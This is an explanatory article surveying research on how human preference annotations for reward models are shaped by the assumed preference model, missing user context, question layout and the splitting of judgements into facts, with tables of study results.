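When the team trained reward functions on these answers, the choice of formula mattered most when there was little data. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return formula, but with about 180 or more, both did so almost every time. The researchers had also collected extra comparisons purely to improve partial return's results. Without those extra comparisons, partial return produced worse driving than choosing moves at random.

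Many experiments save money by replacing annotators with software that answers according to partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rejects this approach, citing the finding that the software's answers don't match people's.

### Reading regret as reward

Methods based on partial return have worked well even though it seems to describe people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people answer according to regret while the software assumes partial return, the software still finds a number for each step that fits the answers, but that number measures how much worse the step was than the best one available. In the car example, steering at the wall would get about −100, while the unavoidable scrape and the crash itself would get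 0.

An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can still behave perfectly. The best action in every situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. In simulations, agents learned faster from these numbers than from the real reward.

Errors in the learned numbers cause the trouble. Comparisons of equally long clips don't reveal whether all the numbers are slightly too high or too low. If they are too high, an agent might gain points by going round in a circle, in which case it will circle forever instead of finishing the task. If every circle loses points, the agent will try to end the task even when it would do better to carry on.

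Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated annotators. They compared agents that treated the numbers as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the highest total an agent could get by going in a circle correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding steps that always earn zero after the end of a task made the errors smaller but didn't remove them.

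Even accurate numbers would be less useful than a real reward function if the surroundings changed. For example, a penalty for crashing still makes sense after somebody moves a wall, but a penalty for steering left at a particular spot may not.

### Changing the annotators instead of the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers to match a developer's formula, instead of looking for a better formula. They used the delivery van again and taught everyone the same rewards, but some groups got extra information, training or a different question. The table gives the share of answers that matched the choice each measure favours.

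| Change | Measure | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the measure for each clip | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training people to use the measure | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training with the van, then testing in a space game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
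| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the measure had a large effect in groups of 39 to 43 people, although nobody told them to use it. A real developer couldn't display either measure, because calculating it requires the reward function that the annotations are supposed to reveal. People can also disregard a displayed number. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a guide for close comparisons, but in some comparisons most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because movements that score well can look clumsy.

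The training results need more careful interpretation. After the lessons, the researchers asked one group which path had "the highest score so far", which calls for a calculation more than a preference. They also asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Many people in the partial-return group had evidently learned to record answers they didn't fully endorse.

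The reward function learned from the partial-return group's answers led to worse driving than the one learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems. Training people in regret did improve the driving, but the training didn't carry over to their answers in the space game, possibly because they were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second game.

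Changing the question is the easiest method for a developer to copy. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" When people were instead asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", their agreement with the partial return model was about ten percentage points higher. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no clear difference to agreement with the regret model, perhaps because people's preferences were already fairly close to it.

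Each group in the wording experiment had only nine people. The statistical tests treated each person's 50 or so answers as separate observations, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.016 suggests. The researchers also discarded data from 33 of the 60 participants for failing their checks, so the results don't show how less attentive annotators would respond. In a follow-up with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, new wording produced no significant shift towards the intended measure, and one question moved people towards regret when the researchers intended a different measure.

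Still, all three groups in the wording experiment learned the same rewards and judged the same set of clips. Ten points is a large change to come from a few words, and a developer who looked only at the stored choices wouldn't know that the wording had affected them.

### When annotators don't know the best move

The regret model relies on annotators recognising good behaviour when they see it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give an example in which the annotator doesn't. A robot has to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The annotator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. Software that interprets this preference as if the annotator knew the left edge was a dead end will infer that the annotator wants the robot to be on the left.

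Marklund and Van Roy suggest a third measure, bootstrapped return, which adds the annotator's guess about the future to the rewards in the clip. The software learns the guess and the reward function separately, so a mistaken belief about the grid need not lead to a mistaken goal. They prove that this works under certain assumptions and support it with simulations, but they don't test it with human annotators. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make a similar objection to regret. In their version, the annotator only has to guess how the agent on screen would continue, which seems more reasonable to ask of someone who has just watched it.

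*STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment whose results also fit regret badly, although the experiment had another purpose. People compared 20-step clips from recordings of an expert program using a robot arm to open a window. They clearly preferred clips from later in the task, when the arm was closer to finishing. But if the expert was close to optimal throughout, every clip had almost no regret, and the formula would predict little preference. The instructions may have contributed to this preference, since people were told to judge which clip was more beneficial for achieving the task.

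There is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but less evidence that they judge it by regret specifically. The main human evidence for regret comes from one simple driving task, in which people could see the whole map and had just learned what everything was worth. Knox and colleagues made the best route hard to find from most squares, so the result doesn't depend on perfect knowledge, but judging a surgical robot or a long piece of software engineering would require much more expertise.

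### Does this apply to chatbots?

Nobody appears to have tested whether partial return or regret better describes how people compare language-model outputs. Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT may have been learning from regret without realising it, but they supported this with mathematics rather than human data. Assmus and colleagues included a language-model task, but only to compare training algorithms.

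The distinction between regret and partial return may not matter much for single replies. Both replies answer the same prompt, so they start from the same situation. If the conversation ends there, there are no later turns to consider, and regret and partial return predict the same choices.

When a conversation continues, the reply that looks better now may differ from the one that leads to a better result. Suppose a person with credit-card debt asks about buying a car. One reply gives passable general advice, and the other asks about the person's income. The question is little use by itself, but it may lead to much better advice two turns later. An annotator who judges only what is on the screen would choose the general advice, and one who thinks ahead might choose the question. The stored choice doesn't show which kind of judgement the annotator made.

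## Judging without knowing who asked or why

An annotator usually sees a prompt but not who wrote it, why they wrote it or what they already know. For example, if someone asks "Is coffee good for you?", a reply about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but mislead someone with high blood pressure. The annotator has to choose a reply anyway, so they assume something about the asker, often without noticing, and judge for that person. The dataset stores the choice without the assumption. Unlike an annotator who judges a sentence without its article, this annotator may already have all the text that exists.

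In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) use the coffee question to illustrate a very common problem, missing context. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. It labeled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information (a query could have several labels). Three AI models all judged that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed more context.

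In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which some further fact could change. They argue that many preference questions, perhaps most, require non-basic judgements. This may be one reason two annotators choosing between two responses sometimes agree only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

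### Giving judges the missing background

Malaviya and colleagues tested the effect of giving judges this information. Language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each query, with plausible answers, and GPT-4o picked one answer to each. For the coffee question, the context might be that the asker has hypertension. Crowd workers then compared responses from three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the workers nor the models had the context, in the second only the workers had it, and in the third the models also received it before responding. Each setting used 100 queries per pair of models, and three workers judged each comparison.

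| Models | Result | No context | Workers had context | Workers and models had context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Agreement | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| | Wins | 40% to 49% | 41% to 51% | 53% to 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Agreement | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| | Wins | 59% to 38% | 46% to 36% | 56% to 24% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Agreement | 71% | 74% | 74% |
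| | Wins | 39% to 54% | 37% to 50% | 49% to 34% |

Agreement here means the average share of workers who gave the most common answer. It rose in all six cases, but only one rise was statistically significant (Claude and Llama, when the models also had context). Three workers choosing between the two responses at random would score 75% on average, or about 69% if each also called a tie one time in ten. So the workers agreed about as much as chance would predict without context, and only modestly more with it.

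Two rankings reversed, but only when the models had also seen the context and so wrote different responses. When the responses stayed the same and only the workers gained context, the same model stayed ahead in all three pairs, though Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. The reversals therefore seem to reflect how well the models used the context more than the workers' earlier lack of it. Context had a stronger effect on AI judges. Giving it to them for the same responses changed which model led in every pair, although one pair had been almost level.

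Workers who were given context also did a different task, because they checked each response against every follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. Using the same checklist may have made them agree more, whatever the context contained. The checklist could also explain some of why judges with context cited surface features such as style and length less often, by 5 to 7 percentage points.

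Unstated assumptions in replies may favour some users over others. In a further test, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's ordinary replies as more relevant to Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people. This result is tentative, because human ratings of a small sample correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income (1 would be perfect). If it holds, annotators who fit that description would have little reason to notice the assumptions or mark a reply down for them.

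### When context reverses the answer

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the better of two responses depends on the context. In one example, the prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the student is taking a nutrition class, and the second is better if the student is entering a business competition. Every pair of responses in the dataset comes with two contexts that favor opposite responses, so anyone who guesses without the context will be right half the time.

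GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and responses. In a small check, people's choices matched the intended answers for 97% of samples when the context was a short criterion and 95% when it was a scenario. This is far above the usual 65%, but the team had designed the answers to be easy once the context was known. Given the scenario, an ordinary reward model chose correctly 75% of the time, and 96% after training on similar examples.

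The team also worked out how much a wrong guess about context can matter:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

A reward model estimates the difference in value between two responses. When the context has to be guessed, the total error in that estimate is at most the error the model would make with the right context plus the change in its estimate caused by guessing the wrong one.

Adding detail to the context tends to make the responses easier to judge but the context harder to guess. At the extreme, the context could name the better response. Judging would then be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as the original problem.

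The team found something similar with real choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. Without context, the specially trained reward model predicted 77.2% of the choices. It predicted 78.1% when given a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two responses, and 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which response the visitor chose. A context written afterwards can explain almost any choice, even if the visitor didn't have it in mind.

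### Judging for yourself and judging for someone else

The person who asked a question knows things that a stranger's description of the context will leave out. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowd workers chatted with AI models and then rated the conversations. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outsiders read the whole exchange and answered the same questions as if they were the user.

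Users liked a conversation more when they felt that the chatbot's style resembled their own, with correlations of 0.75 in chats about emotional experiences and 0.67 in chats about factual topics. Outsiders' ratings of that resemblance were only weakly related to users' preferences and had no clear relationship with users' own ratings of it. In one chat about moving house, the user gave the lowest score, 1 out of 5, for both preference and resemblance, while the outsiders averaged 3.67 for each.

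Part of the contrast could come from the method. Each user gave both ratings in one sitting, so someone who enjoyed a chat may have rated everything about it highly. The outsiders also disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25 on every question). But they had read the whole conversation, so missing text can't explain why they judged it differently from the users.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, the same model wrote one answer using the person's stored memories and one without them. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about even. When it was instructed to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

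These averages combine very different results for different models. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answers GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 gave with memories, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by 59.5% to 30.7%. The team had picked pairs in which memories made a substantial difference, so the results don't represent everyday use.

The AI judges in the study had the query, both answers and the user's memories, but their choices often didn't match the users'. In comparisons where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time and a ready-made reward model 81%. GPT-5.2 matched the user's choice in 58% of cases, and always picking the answer without memories would have matched it in 55%. Users weren't perfectly consistent either, since those who repeated some comparisons after three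 days picked the same side 68% of the time, but the AI judges' strong lean towards personal answers is a separate problem. The judges seem to have favoured answers that used personal information whether or not the user wanted it.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used outsiders as judges instead. They took real users' conversations from a public dataset, had a model extract facts about each user, and asked three annotators to compare personalised answers with generic ones. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. The comparable figure from users in the memory study is 61.3%, counting ties, but the questions and models were different, so the gap is little evidence of a difference between users and outsiders. Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.325, and they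 conclude that the user should ideally be the judge.

None of these studies had users and human outsiders choose between the same two answers, with and without giving the outsiders information about the user. That experiment would most directly measure what an outsider misses.

### When more context brought less agreement

People who try out AI models informally often use tasks from their own work and judge the answers by their own standards, a practice known as "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by rewriting standard coding problems for four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. AI judges then compared models on each user's behalf. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised ones. It won 6% when the problems were reworded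 without personal details, so new wording alone doesn't explain the reversal.

Six graduate students checked a sample of the AI judgements, and their agreement with each other collapsed on the personalised problems:

| Problems | Agreement between students | Pairings of two students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.4% ± 15.0 | 35 |
| Personalised | 40.0% ± 43.1 | 24 |

These samples are very small. The paper's main text gives 24 original and 8 personalised items, but the counts in its results table imply 22 and 10. The same counts imply that one personalised item, shown to all six students, supplied 15 of the 24 pairings. If the students split three against three on that item, only 6 of its 15 pairings would agree, or 40%.

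Itzhak and colleagues call the result for personalised problems inconclusive and give plausible reasons for the disagreement. Personalised prompts produced longer answers, which some students skimmed. The students also had to judge on behalf of a programmer whose technical preferences they might not share or understand. The AI judges agreed with each other on every personalised item, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because the team had selected items on which at least two of the judges agreed.

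These results may differ from Malaviya and colleagues' because the kind of context was different. Malaviya's workers received short answers that they could check one at a time, while the students had to imagine what a whole person would want.

### How one score hides different assumptions

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes what the annotator assumed about the asker, as well as the annotator's identity, mood and instructions. They write the value of a response a in hidden context z as u(a, z). The reward model has to give the response a single score, whatever the hidden context was.

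They prove that training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over all n responses, and p is the share of annotators who prefer a to b (comparing a response with itself counts as half a win). A response scores well if annotators usually prefer it to the alternatives.

Suppose there are three replies to the credit-card question: A advises keeping the old car and paying off the debt, B suggests buying a cheap used car, and C explains how to finance a new one. The user didn't say whether the old car still runs. Imagine that 55% of annotators assume it does and rank the replies A, B, C, while 45% assume it has broken down and rank them B, C, A.

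| Reply | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

A wins a majority against each rival, but B has the highest total because it beats C every time, so the reward model ranks B first. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. These scores predict that 63% of annotators will choose B over A, but only 45% do.

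If the developer had left out C, A would have beaten B by 55% to 45%. So the order of A and B depends on which other replies the annotators saw. Annotators who understood this could also exploit it. If everyone in the 55% group pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, and A would win.

B may still be a sensible choice for a developer who can't find out whether the car runs, since nobody ranks it last. Whether it is the best choice on average depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons don't record. Suppose the first group values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second values B, C and A at 10, 9 and 0. B then averages 9.45 and A 5.5. If the values, in the same order, are instead 10, 1 and 0 for the first group and 2, 1 and 0 for the second, A still averages 5.5 but B only 1.45. Everyone makes the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan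 and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Their choices teach the chatbot to leave the grants out, which benefits these users only a little but greatly harms the students who need the money.

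Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the reward model generally ranks responses by their average value. The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, whereas developers compare whatever their current model produces. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write a vast range of responses and changes as developers collect more data. The three-reply example therefore shows that hidden context can distort the ranking, but not how often it does.

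Siththaranjan and colleagues did find a practical effect in an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. A model trained on all the choices, with no record of which question each annotator had answered, did so 25.1% of the time.

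The team then trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that a response's value depends on something hidden. When they ranked responses by the low end of the range, the harmful answer ranked higher 13.4% of the time, and accuracy at recognising helpful answers to harmless prompts fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method can flag a disputed response without anyone recording the context, but it can't identify what the missing context is.

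### The case against adding context

One remedy is to tell annotators more, but the extra information may be invented. GPT-4 made up the students in Pitis and colleagues' dataset, and language models wrote Malaviya and colleagues' follow-up questions. When people checked a sample of those questions, they considered about 76% important. Annotators who learn that the coffee drinker has hypertension can answer more consistently, but the real person who typed the question may have been healthy, so the annotators' agreement isn't evidence of what that person wanted.

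Facts extracted from real conversations can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,225 cases in which annotators doubted an extracted fact. In 54% of them, the model had generalised from too little evidence, for example by deciding that someone "is learning French" after one translation request. In others, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter. An annotator who trusted such a profile would be judging responses based on a mistaken picture of the user.

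Accurate details can mislead too, if they invite stereotypes. The follow-up questions in Malaviya and colleagues' study covered age, gender, income, culture and political views. An annotator told that an asker has a low income may choose the reply they imagine poor people would like. None of these experiments measured how often annotators do this, but participants in the memory study tended to dislike answers that assumed more about them than their question had established, which gives some reason to worry that askers would dislike replies chosen this way. Most details may also be irrelevant to any given prompt. Zhang and colleagues' annotators thought that only about 20% of the facts they saw should affect the answer, even though a model had already screened the combinations of users and prompts.

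Collecting real context about users means they give up some privacy. In the memory study, people built profiles from their ChatGPT histories. They could edit the profiles before submitting them and were told to leave out sensitive information, and the researchers never uploaded full conversations. A company that sent similar profiles to thousands of outside annotators would be asking its users to give up much more privacy. Letting users judge their own answers avoids this, but someone who needs advice about debt will often find it hard to tell whether the advice is correct.

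Context also takes time to read. Malaviya and colleagues allowed seven minutes and paid $1.75 for each comparison, and the students in Itzhak and colleagues' study needed about an hour to make twelve. At those rates, a developer with a fixed budget would collect far fewer comparisons.

Developers could save much of this effort by adding context only where it would change the answer. Pitis and colleagues suggest spending some of the annotation budget on specifying context instead of ranking responses to ambiguous prompts. For the debt question, annotators could note "assuming the old car still runs" beside their choice. The notes would reveal nothing about the asker, and the developer would learn that the 55% and the 45% had made different assumptions about the car rather than disagreeing about what makes good advice.

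## Splitting one question into several

An annotator who sees a whole reply and knows who asked for it may still answer only part of the question about it. For the credit-card question, a developer might ask annotators which reply is better, or might ask whether each reply is accurate and whether it is safe, then use the answers to work out which is better.

Developers often split a question because the broad version produces too much disagreement. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a project that collected safety judgements of chatbot answers. In the first two weeks, crowd workers judged whether each answer was safe and ranked answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, all in one task. They disagreed so much about harmlessness that a large portion of the rankings was unusable. Some disputes concerned how far a wrong answer counts as harmful, and others how an assistant should handle subjects such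 as gun control. The team then replaced the single question about harm with 14 specific categories, and credits this change with a significant part of a later improvement in the annotations.

Narrower questions are often easier to agree on, but people don't simply give the same opinion in smaller pieces.

### One screen or two

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how much the layout of two questions affects annotators' answers when the items and definitions stay the same. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific to judge 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. A tweet could contain either, both or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial, and the team randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people judged each tweet in each layout.

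| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

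The highest rate of hate speech is a quarter above the lowest, for the same tweets and the same definition.

The single screen produced the lowest rates of both labels. It is also probably the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators ticked boxes in a list with hate speech at the top, and Kern and colleagues suggest that some people stopped after ticking one box that fitted. Survey researchers call settling for a good-enough answer in this way satisficing. Seeing the two labels side by side may also have made people look for a difference between them. The tutorial could have encouraged this, since it defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", although it also said that a tweet could contain both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the team regrets not including a version with the boxes in the opposite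 order.

Question order mattered most when people answered one question for all their tweets and then went through them again for the other. They labeled tweets as offensive 4.6 percentage points more often when that question came first, and as hate speech 1.7 points more often when that one did. People may have been bored or tired by the time they saw the same 50 tweets again. When the two questions alternated, order made almost no difference to the share of tweets labeled offensive and changed the share labeled hate speech by 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as highly significant, but in a simple comparison of the two percentages it is only about two standard errors, so it deserves less confidence than the larger gaps.

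Splitting the questions across two screens raised the rate of labels in Kern and colleagues' experiment but lowered it in an earlier one they cite, by Beck and colleagues (2022). In the earlier experiment, annotators found offensive language in 40.0% of tweets when both questions were on one screen, but in only 35.4% or 33.8%, depending on the order, when the questions were on two. These opposite results suggest that developers can't correct for the layout by assuming that separate questions always produce more labels.

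Some tweets also received different labels in different layouts. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each layout. Between pairs of layouts, Krippendorff's alpha for these labels was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Not all of this disagreement comes from the layout, because two groups of three people using the same layout would also have disagreed about some tweets. The experiment didn't repeat a layout to find out how many. For offensive language, however, the single screen's labels agreed less with those from each other layout (0.63 to 0.66) than the other layouts' labels agreed among themselves (0.70 to 0.74).

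The team then trained copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout, and tested them on held-out labels from all five. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%. For offensive language, the copy trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, all five scored between 68.1% and 70.4%. These differences are small, and the models were no better at predicting labels from the layout they were trained on than labels from another.

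Models with similar accuracy can still make different decisions. For offensive language, the single-screen model's predictions agreed with those of the other models at only 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. A moderation team comparing these models by accuracy would see a gap of two or three points, but its choice would noticeably change which tweets were removed. Kern and colleagues found no clearly best layout and suggest using several.

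### The same test on language models

Using AI labels doesn't avoid the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, label the same 3,000 tweets using 12 prompt designs. The designs differed in whether they asked the two questions together (in either order) or separately, whether a prompt contained one tweet or six, and whether it asked the model how confident it was. The team ran every combination of model and design three times.

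The median agreement was 0.91 between runs with the same design, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels), and 0.76 when the design changed, measured by Cohen's kappa. The real drop is probably larger, because the 0.76 compares majority labels from three runs, which removes some random variation, while the 0.91 compares single runs. A developer who checks an AI annotator by running the same prompt several times would therefore miss most of the instability.

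The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the share labelled as offensive language by 5.9 percentage points on average, while asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points. Batches of six raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

An estimate of the share of tweets that are offensive, based on 3,000 tweets, usually has a 95% margin of error of ±1.5 points. Reiter and colleagues calculate that this grows to ±1.6 after adding variation between runs, ±11.1 after then adding the choice of design, and ±12.8 after then adding the choice of model. Labelling more tweets would reduce only the original ±1.5 points.

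Rates varied more between designs for the models than for people. The models' standard deviation across designs was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 across the five human layouts. The model figures exclude designs that asked for confidence, because no human layout did. But half of the remaining designs used batches of six, which had no exact human equivalent, so the comparison doesn't establish that models are more sensitive than people to the same change.

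Combining the questions had opposite effects on people and models. People reported offensive language about six points less often on the single screen than in the other layouts. Models reported it more often when asked both questions together, by 2.7 points when offensive language came first and by 1.1 points when hate speech came first, the order that more closely matches the human screen. A developer who tests a questionnaire on people and then gives it to a model can't assume that the same layout will have the same effect. Reiter and colleagues tested seven models, none of them Claude or Gemini, so the results may not apply to those models.

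### Asking for facts and applying the rule afterwards

Developers can also ask annotators only for facts and use a rule to make the decision. For example, a forum that bans threats and obscene language could ask annotators whether a comment contains either, and have software remove it if so. This looks more objective than asking people whether the comment should be removed, and developers can reuse the labels if the rule changes.

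In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two methods lead to the same verdicts. They invented four rules, each with three features, any one of which broke the rule.

| Setting | Features that break the rule |
|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
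| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Forum comments | Negative comments about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 workers on Mechanical Turk judged each one under each method. One group didn't know about the rule and said only whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation whenever a worker reported at least one feature. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified the answer.

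In all four settings, the researchers counted more violations when they applied the rule afterwards. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The methods should give the same result, because someone who thinks that a meal contains a lot of fried food, and knows that the school forbids it, should conclude that the meal breaks the rule.

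The two groups gave significantly different answers about 37.8% of individual meals, and about 63% of the meals whose features were in dispute. For comments, the overall figure was only 3.5%, which chance alone could produce at a 5% significance threshold, although the average difference across all comments was statistically significant. The team picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. A random sample of lunches or dogs would contain more easy cases, so the average gap would probably be smaller.

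One possible reason is that the people reporting features had less context. A skirt that seems ordinary for a night out may seem short for an office. To test this, the team explained the purpose to a third group before asking about the features, for example that they were judging whether clothes were suitable for an office or school, or whether meals were "healthy and wholesome". This group knew what kind of situation to imagine, but not that marking a feature would count as a violation. In all four settings, its verdicts still differed significantly from those of the people who had read the rule. For meals and dogs, the explanation made no significant difference.

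### Why the verdicts were harsher

Part of the gap could be simple arithmetic. Suppose a worker wrongly reports an absent feature 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in three questions is:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The rule would therefore wrongly flag 27% of acceptable items. The figure would be 10% if the mistakes always occurred together and 30% if they never did. It rises with more questions. With 14 categories of harm and an error rate of 2% in each, about 25% of harmless answers would be flagged if any one category were enough. The rule also makes real violations less likely to be missed, because a worker who misses one feature may still notice another.

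However, this explanation accounts only for a difference in verdicts, and the two groups' answers already differed before anyone combined them. The people who didn't know the rule reported 11 of the 12 features more often than those who did.

This evidence is weakened because people who read the rule gave their verdict and marked the features on the same screen. Someone who had decided to let a dog stay might have left "large" unmarked to be consistent. Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference in verdicts when they asked about the features first, so the leniency doesn't seem to depend on people committing to a verdict first.

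They suggest that people who know the rule give the item the benefit of the doubt. Ruling that a dog can't live in the building harms someone, while wrongly calling it large is only inaccurate. This explanation is plausible, but Balagopalan said in MIT News' *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* (2023) that the team hadn't explicitly tested why the difference occurs. Questions about facts also don't always make people harsher. In a classic experiment by Simon and Mahan, which Balagopalan and colleagues cite, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act.

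The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of verdicts, then tested them on verdicts from people who had read the rule. The models trained on verdicts the researchers had inferred from features were less accurate and classified too many items as violations. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

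These tests treat the direct verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how people enforce a rule. A school that thinks its staff are too lenient about fried food might prefer the stricter labels. But it should choose them for that reason, not because it believes a list of facts is neutral.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

When several annotators judge the same item, the developer must also choose whether to apply the recombination rule to each person's answers and then count votes, or to count votes on each question and then apply the rule to the results.

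Suppose three annotators judge a reply to the debt question. They all agree that a reply is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority finds the reply accurate and a majority finds it safe, so a developer who counts votes on each question will accept it. A developer who instead asks each annotator for an overall verdict will reject it by two votes to one. Every annotator answered consistently, and both developers used majority voting and the same definition of an acceptable reply.

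The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise whenever several judges decide a case that depends on more than one issue. In the standard example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges can find that there was a valid contract, and two can find that the defendant broke it, while only one finds both and therefore thinks the defendant liable.

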